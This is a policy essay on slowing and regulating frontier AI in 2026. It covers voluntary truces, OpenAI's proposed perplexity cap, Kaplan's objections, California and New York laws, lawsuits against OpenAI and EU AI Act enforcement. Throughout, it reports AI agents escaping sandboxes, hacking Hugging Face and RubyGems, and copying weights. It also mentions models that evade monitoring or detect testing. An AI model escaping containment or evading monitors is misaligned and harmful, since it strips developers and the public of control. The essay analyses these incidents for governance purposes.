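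The game assumes that the companies play only once. Suppose instead that they play every year, and each pauses until the other races, then races every year after that. A company that breaks the truce gets 4 this year and 1 in every later year, instead of 3 every year, so it gains 1 now and loses 2 a year afterwards. Keeping the truce is better for the company if it gives each year's payoff at least a third of the weight it gives the previous year's, which is a low bar for a business. So a voluntary truce could last, provided that each company can see what the other is doing and that a one-year lead doesn't decide the race. The second condition is doubtful if AI can speed up its own development, because the company that breaks the truce might get too far ahead for the other to punish it.

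Two AI companies have paused some of their work. OpenAI says that in September 2026 it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing. Anthropic suspended its riskiest reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, according to a post titled *anthropic has some alignment problems*. In the game set out above, neither company would have paused. They may have done so partly because an accident with a company's own agents threatens that company more than its rivals, which lowers its payoff from carrying on. But each company chose when to stop and could choose when to start again, and OpenAI said its pause came "at a real competitive cost".

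In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a plan published that month for slowing down together, Amodei (2026) tries to supply the missing inspection. He promises that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

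A bank supervisor, however, is backed by a regulator. Amodei's evaluators could make a breach much more likely to be discovered, but they could not order Anthropic to stop, and his promise covers only Anthropic until governments require the same of other companies. He treats limits on the pace of progress as a separate step that companies must take together. He says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Seven months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, its chief executive wanted the industry to slow down but still did not offer to slow Anthropic down if others did not.

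### OpenAI's proposal for a limit on intelligence

A truce also needs an agreed limit that nobody may exceed. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reported that people at an AI conference in Berkeley in October were discussing limits on how smart a model may be. He attributed the urgency partly to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that the whole industry adopt such limits.

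On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

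The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. The developer takes a text that the model has not seen and records the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. (Models work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

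If a model gave the right word a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second, its perplexity on those two words is 4, the same as if it had chosen each time among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss.

One advantage of basing a limit on perplexity is that perplexity has kept tracking progress while many other tests became too easy to be useful, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Another is that a limit on perplexity, unlike one on training compute, accounts for better methods in pretraining, the first stage of training.

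A limit on pretraining loss might start to bind quickly. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, the company would reach in one year a limit that would have taken seven at the old rate. Other developers can't compare their models with OpenAI's figures, though, because loss depends on the text used to measure it, so a shared limit would need a shared test that nobody had trained on.

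Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first problem is that loss measures only pretraining and misses what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on a combined measure of ability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable.

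Kaplan's second objection is that the number is easy to game, since a developer can train a model in a way that worsens its loss without making it less able. For example, a model that gives the right word a probability of 0.9 every time has a perplexity of 1.11. If its developer makes it report 0.6 instead, the perplexity rises to 1.67, but the right word is still always the model's first choice. A developer near the limit could therefore appear to be well short of it while its model stayed almost as able.

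He also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of simulated tasks for this kind of training, and it has evidence that faulty tasks contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore make development more dangerous while appearing to slow it down.

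OpenAI's proposal would have no way to be enforced even if its measure were perfect. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to a company that did not. Perplexity also compares models with each other, so somebody would have to decide which score counts as too far above people. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since developers would have to show that they had safeguards before they went further, which is the burden of proof Russell wants. But without a penalty, a company that crossed the line would be in the same position as one that raced in the game. The same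 post also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

Kaplan suggests tracking three things besides loss: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. The second is hard to measure in a model that can tell when it is being tested. The third depends on what happens inside each company, so outsiders could not check it without the kind of access Amodei has offered evaluators.

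## State laws and lawsuits in the United States

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so states have acted first. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and a company that violates its own framework can face a fine. Earlier bills in both states would have prohibited companies from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop them, but neither current law includes these provisions. State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI under older laws, and California's suit could restrict the company's model development more than either new law does.

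### Two laws and a vetoed bill

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopaedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, which took effect in January 2026. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The rewritten Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

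AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, has the full terms of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate published the full terms of the amended New York bill.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
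| Developers covered | All developers of such models, whatever their revenue | All, but most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | As in SB 53, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Main duties | A safety plan and a way to shut down before training; tests and safeguards before use or release; yearly outside audits | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | As in SB 53, with a more detailed framework; file a statement of ownership and contacts |
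| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general, and a new state office for the filing duty |
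| Power to forbid training or release | A court, at the attorney general's request | None | None on grounds of danger |

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a fifth of the computation used in the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. The New York law does not cover companies that only use or build on someone else's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

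The main duty in SB 53 is to write, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from internal use. The company chooses its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore lawfully withdraw a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, as long as it published the change and explained why.

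SB 53 does cover some activity before release. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company picks. In New York, the state office has to agree to the schedule. These summaries could alert officials to a danger that no customer has seen, but neither law lets the officials order the company to stop.

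The main penalties in both laws apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has nothing to sell yet could train a frontier model. It would have to send the state some reports, but the Act sets no fine for failing to send them.

One part of the New York law resembles a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not whether the model is safe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

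### The powers that legislators gave up

SB 1047 would have imposed requirements at several stages of a model's development. Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft, write a plan for testing it, and be able to quickly shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. Before using the model for anything besides training and evaluation, even inside the company, the developer had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it beyond training and evaluation. Cloud providers had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model, and be able to cut them off.

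The developer would still have made the first judgement about its own model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyses an earlier draft, from March 2024, that went further and would have had a state entity oversee the development of these models. The final bill had a nine-member board to approve rules on thresholds and audits, but the board had no authority over any particular model.

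Supporters thought the danger justified these powers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) opens with a statement by current and former employees of frontier companies, who warned of risks up to human extinction. Eight members of Congress from California opposed the bill. Newsom argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting.

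Newsom was right that a model's size is a poor measure of its danger, and it becomes a worse one as training methods improve. But SB 53, which he signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds a revenue test that exempts more developers from the main duties. A better objection to SB 1047 is that "unreasonable risk" is vague. Courts can apply similar words to surgeons and carmakers because they can compare a defendant's conduct with decades of normal practice. Frontier AI has no such history, so two competent evaluators could disagree about whether releasing a model was reasonable.

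New York's legislators made a similar trade. The version they first passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, unless that use was for training, development or testing. The attorney general could seek a court order, or penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

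Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul offered to replace the whole bill with a near copy of SB 53. Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline, a duty to report incidents that a company reasonably believes have happened, and the new office. They lost the ban on unsafe releases and a definition of covered companies based on computing costs, which would have included more Chinese developers and well-funded companies with little revenue.

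Andrews reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, and quotes the official argument that a shared standard would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". That argument has some merit, since developers sell the same model in both states and conflicting tests would cost money without making anyone safer. But it isn't a reason to choose the weaker standard. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, took comfort in having shown that SB 53 was "merely a first step".

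### The first year of SB 53

California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53 so far, although outsiders have twice accused OpenAI of breaking it. Nolan (2026) reported in February that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in breach of its own safety commitments. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. In September the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026). Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, so the Midas Project could do little more than publicise its findings.

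In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. This was the most serious incident of the year, but the state said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two cover stolen model weights and loss of control, but only when someone is hurt or killed. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

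SB 1047 defined reportable incidents more broadly. They included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report the hack within 72 hours. The bill's ban on dangerous use might still not have applied, because it exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was testing the models at the time.

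A tighter reporting deadline would not have stopped the attack either. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and a company can't report an incident before it knows about it. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' role only when Hugging Face contacted it. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

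The public can't easily judge how well companies are complying, because the Act keeps incident reports and assessments of internal use out of public records. The state's annual summaries, due from January 2027, will leave out the companies' names.

### What a million-dollar fine can deter

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, and only companies with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 17 hours of sales. OpenAI has said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

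In the race game set out earlier, a penalty works only if its size multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a company expects a new model to earn $1 billion a year, and its framework requires one more week of tests. Skipping the tests brings in about $19 million sooner. If the attorney general catches and proves a quarter of such violations, the penalty must exceed about $77 million to deter the company. A fine of $1 million would deter only violations worth less than $250,000.

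An attorney general could charge several violations at once, and bad publicity adds to the company's losses. But reaching the necessary amount would take 77 violations, each fined at the maximum. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion in computing could have brought a $100 million penalty, which is enough in this example. That penalty applied only if the violation had caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

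Raising the fine in SB 53 would make companies more careful to follow the frameworks they publish, but it wouldn't make those frameworks stricter. A company that publishes a permissive framework and follows it owes no penalty under SB 53 for building a dangerous model.

### The federal effort to displace state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that could remove even the duties that state AI laws impose. The order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Davis Wright Tremaine, its stated aim is to avoid 50 conflicting sets of state rules. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that the order directs the Justice Department to bring challenges and that the RAISE Act could be a target.

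The order can't repeal a state law by itself. Federal law overrides conflicting state law (pre-emption), but this usually requires an Act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. Without one, the Justice Department has to persuade a court that the state law is unconstitutional, for example because it burdens trade between states too heavily.

Congress rejected an earlier proposal to ban state AI regulation, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general then opposed adding similar language to the annual defence bill. The Federal Communications Commission also inquired into whether it could displace the state laws.

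There is a reasonable case for one national rule, since a frontier model trained in one state reaches users in all of them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom himself presented SB 53 as a model for other states in the absence of a federal framework. The danger is that Congress or the courts will remove the state laws and nothing will replace them. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, warned against giving Congress sole authority because it had long been deadlocked on data protection, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

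Almost a year later, the order has not overturned either law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order was issued and signed the final amendments in March 2026, and SB 53 remains in force. Congress had not settled the matter as of late November, and *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argued that states should protect their citizens unless it did. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so one of the federal bills with a pre-emption clause could override it if enacted.

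### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits can influence companies without anyone having to decide in advance what a safe model looks like. In a January 2026 session with members of his association, Russell argued that liability leads to safety through insurance. A company that has to pay for the harm its product does will want insurance. The insurer would then have to pay the claims, so it requires safety measures before it agrees to cover the company.

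For example, if a developer's models have a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, an insurer has to charge at least $20 million a year to break even on average. If better monitoring halves that chance, the premium can fall by $10 million a year, so the developer saves money if the monitoring costs less than that. No regulator or court has to specify the monitoring.

Russell's example is electricity. Early wiring in homes often caused fires and electrocutions, and insurers jointly set up Underwriters Laboratories, which still tests and certifies electrical products. Russell thinks electricity would have spread much more slowly without it. Software companies have mostly avoided this pressure by disclaiming liability in their user agreements. Stellar Moments reports that he cited a Microsoft licence limiting the company's liability to $5 and called it "a rude sign". SB 1047 would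 have voided contract terms that waived liability for violating it.

His other example, meant to show that weak regulation can damage an industry, is the Boeing 737 Max. He put the total cost of the two crashes at about $80 billion and said that the United States lost its lead in commercial aviation to Airbus for years. The example is less convincing as an argument for liability, because Boeing rushed the aircraft to market even though it could already be sued for enormous sums over crashes.

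Electrical fires were also much easier to insure against, because there were enough of them for insurers to learn which products caused them and how much each precaution helped. Insurers could do the same for common AI failures such as bad medical advice or leaked data, but they have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. Russell himself wants liability in addition to proof before deployment.

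### The suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability (which does not require proof of carelessness) and public nuisance. The state is seeking damages, the surrender of profits, a court order changing the company's conduct and up to $10,000 for each violation. If a court counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, the penalties could reach $10 billion, far more than any penalty in SB 53.

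Florida's suit targets ChatGPT, a product already on sale, so a victory could force OpenAI to change the chatbot without affecting how it trains its next model.

California's case is different because it concerns development. In August, Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face hack, and at the end of September it subpoenaed OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Pennsylvania meanwhile joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California sued OpenAI on 16 November.

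The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with models. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. The title page cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large, but does not cite SB 53.

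Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

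Pusateri's answer may be a fair complaint about the state's choice of defendant, but it also implies that the danger goes well beyond OpenAI. A court order would bind only OpenAI, although other developers might change their testing to avoid being sued next. If Bonta wins, the order could cover training and internal testing, which SB 53 leaves to each company's framework. The judge would have to decide what safe testing requires without a standard from the legislature. The state filed the case four months after the hack, so if a similar accident did lasting damage, even a quick victory would come too late to prevent it.

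### When damages are not enough

The threat of damages deters a company only up to what it can pay. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion takes a risk that could cause $10 trillion of harm. It can lose at most a tenth of that, so it has reason to spend only about a tenth as much on prevention as the danger justifies. The threat of damages does not deter a company from risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

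Compulsory insurance would help with losses that are large but still insurable, because a developer would have to find an insurer willing to examine its practices before it could operate. US law already requires each nuclear power site to carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the whole industry contributes to a pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps liability at about that amount, and insurers can run out of money, so a similar scheme for AI would leave the worst catastrophes mostly uncovered.

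Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in 2024 that when a company causes a smaller accident, courts should also charge it for the catastrophe it risked. For example, a careless practice might have a 10% chance each year of causing a $10 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe adds $100 million a year to the expected harm, but the company could never pay for it if it happened. A court could instead add $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened. Since that would be about once in ten years, the company would expect to pay an average of $100 million a year in punitive damages, which would give it a reason to change the practice before a catastrophe.

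The proposal fits incidents such as the Hugging Face hack, which did limited damage but revealed a larger danger. But it requires a court to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and a tenfold error in that estimate means a tenfold error in the damages. The award in this example is also 100 times the actual loss, while the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the loss, so legislators would probably have to create a new kind of penalty. A near miss that harms nobody also gives no one an ordinary claim for damages.

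Causation is another obstacle. If a terrorist uses a model to help make a weapon, the developer can argue that the terrorist caused the deaths, or that the same information was in a library. The first version of the RAISE Act addressed this by holding the developer responsible for harm caused by another person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable result, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. The amended Act dropped that test, and victims have no right to sue under the Act. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace a model's actions back to it, which might have produced better evidence.

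Even with strong evidence, victims won't be able to collect damages from some of those responsible. A court can't make an anonymous person running stolen weights pay, and victims may recover little from a foreign developer with no assets in the United States. They could try suing the company that published or failed to protect the weights. That would give American companies a reason to be more careful, but it would do nothing about models published abroad.

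## The European Union and China

The European Union and China both impose rules on AI developers anywhere in the world that want access to their customers. The EU can make a company take a model off the European market, and China makes public AI services pass a test before they launch. No other regimes in force come closer to controlling a model before the public gets it. But both sets of rules focus on the sale or launch of a product, and neither clearly allows an official to stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally.

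### Europe's duties on the largest models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, covers general-purpose AI models. All providers of these models must meet documentation and copyright requirements. Providers face heavier requirements for models with "systemic risk", which are models as capable as the most advanced ones and whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm across the EU.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. A developer can try to persuade the European Commission, the EU's executive body, that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example because it has very many users. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. Developers plan their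 computing in advance, so the notice can arrive before training has finished.

Article 55 of the Act gives the provider of such a model four duties:

- to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from development
- to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- to protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack

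The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). However, the developer makes its own assessment and does not need permission to release a model, whereas the operator of a nuclear plant has to wait for the regulator to agree.

### The Code of Practice

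Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing or protection is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, independent experts prepared it with input from model providers and others. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

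That chapter requires signatories to write a safety framework that divides each risk into measurable levels and specifies which are unacceptable. They run lighter tests at chosen points during development and a full assessment before release, and they send the Commission a report on the model. They also promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable.

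This promise resembles the one companies made in Seoul in 2024, but a regulator now receives the paperwork and can fine a company that breaks the underlying law. The company still chooses its own risk levels and supplies most of the evidence about whether its model has reached them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter whose signatories, including Stuart Russell, object to this and want the EU to be able to check what companies declare about their computing and test results.

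The Code's most precise rules are about reporting incidents. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. It has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. California normally allows 15 days.

### What the Commission can order

The duties on new models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

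The European Commission acts through its AI Office, which can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access evaluators can get. They can ask for the weights, the source code and everything a company's own employees can see. They can also require the company to switch off logging so that it can't record what they tested.

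Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask for three kinds of measure. The provider may have to comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before asking for access or measures.

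The Act says that the Commission may "request" these things, but a provider that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for one violation in California. In the earlier example, a penalty had to exceed about $77 million to deter a company from skipping a week of tests. The European maximum is higher than that for any company with revenue above about $2.6 billion. A $600 million fine would still not deter a company that expected to gain $5 billion by releasing first, though losing access to the European market might.

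The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed many rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models unchanged. It also gave the AI Office new powers to enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and impose daily penalties. These powers apply to AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, but not to the model itself. The AI Office can also enter only premises in the EU, and most frontier developers train their models elsewhere.

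### One model from training to recall

The invented company from the first section, which finished training a model in March and planned to sell it in September, shows when the Commission could act. Suppose it is in California, has signed the Code, already sells older models in Europe and plans to sell this one there too.

Training starts in January and will take 4 × 10²⁶ operations over 80 days. The run crosses the European threshold on the second day. The company knew it would, so it has already notified the Commission. From this point the Commission can ask questions, but it has no express power to stop the run, and it would struggle to show that a half-trained model is dangerous.

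Suppose, as before, that an agent copies the weights to a rented cluster in May and a thief takes them in June. The Code's five-day reporting deadline starts only when the company becomes aware of the breach, and the company's security team can't see that cluster. If nobody notices until July, the Commission will hear about the theft weeks after it happened.

The Commission could then use an urgent power in its July 2026 regulation. If there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can order interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". This is the Commission's first express power to stop anything in the story. It could block the September sale, but the company could go on using the model in California, and the thief would keep the copy. The company might also challenge the order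 in court, because the AI Act itself doesn't mention interim measures against models, and the Commission can't give itself powers that the Act doesn't provide.

If nobody intervenes, the model goes on sale in Europe in September, and from then on the Commission's authority is clear. In October, researchers find that the model gives useful help with a dangerous virus. The Commission demands the test results, evaluates the model and asks the company to add safeguards. When the safeguards fail, it requests a recall. The model runs on the company's own servers, so the company cuts off its European customers within hours. But it can still sell the model in the rest of the world unless other governments object. If the company had published the weights, it could not have recalled them, even if it cooperated fully.

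### Whether the Act covers unreleased models

The summer's accidents made the Act's coverage of unreleased models a practical question. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models got into real organisations' systems during testing.

The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act provides good support for this. Article 55 mentions risks from development, and the duty to notify can arise before training is complete. The Act's preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes in some cases, but states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat later versions built from the same large training run as the same model. If a company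 has already released one version in Europe, a more dangerous internal version may therefore be covered.

The opposing case rests on the articles that define what the Act covers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the July amendments left these articles in place. The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and it excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market. A company's own use of an AI system counts as putting the system into service only if that use is in the EU, so running a model internally in San Francisco does not count.

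The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather reliable data. An agent that breaks out of a test and attacks a real company is acting in the real world, but this definition fits a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool much better than it fits an accidental escape.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions. MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, reports that some lawmakers and legal experts doubt whether the law is sufficient and ask whether the EU should update it.

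The Commission probably has the better argument for a model that a company later sells in Europe. A duty to reduce risks before release would make little sense if the law ignored everything done before release, and the Commission can inspect the records afterwards. Its argument is much weaker for a model that the company never intends to sell there. A start-up that has released nothing in Europe is not yet a "provider" under the Act's definition. A company could therefore train an extremely capable model outside the EU and use it only to speed up its own research, without having any obligations to the Commission.

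The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A company would have difficulty claiming the research exemption for a model it also planned to sell.

### The first four months of enforcement

According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. More than 30 companies received requests.

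The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents before its powers took effect, Foo reported on 31 July in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He also raised the possibility of a recall, the first time the Commission had publicly done so over particular incidents, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

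In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). One subject was whether the companies test models in environments that the models can't break out of. The Act's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting about the incidents on 9 October (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). By late November the Commission was asking both companies for more details, including the number of incidents and what the companies had since changed.

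These requests have at least tested whether companies report accidents. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The models were still in testing, so the Commission evidently thinks the reporting duty can apply before release. The Commission could not yet fine anyone in May, and it has not announced a fine, restriction or recall since its enforcement powers took effect.

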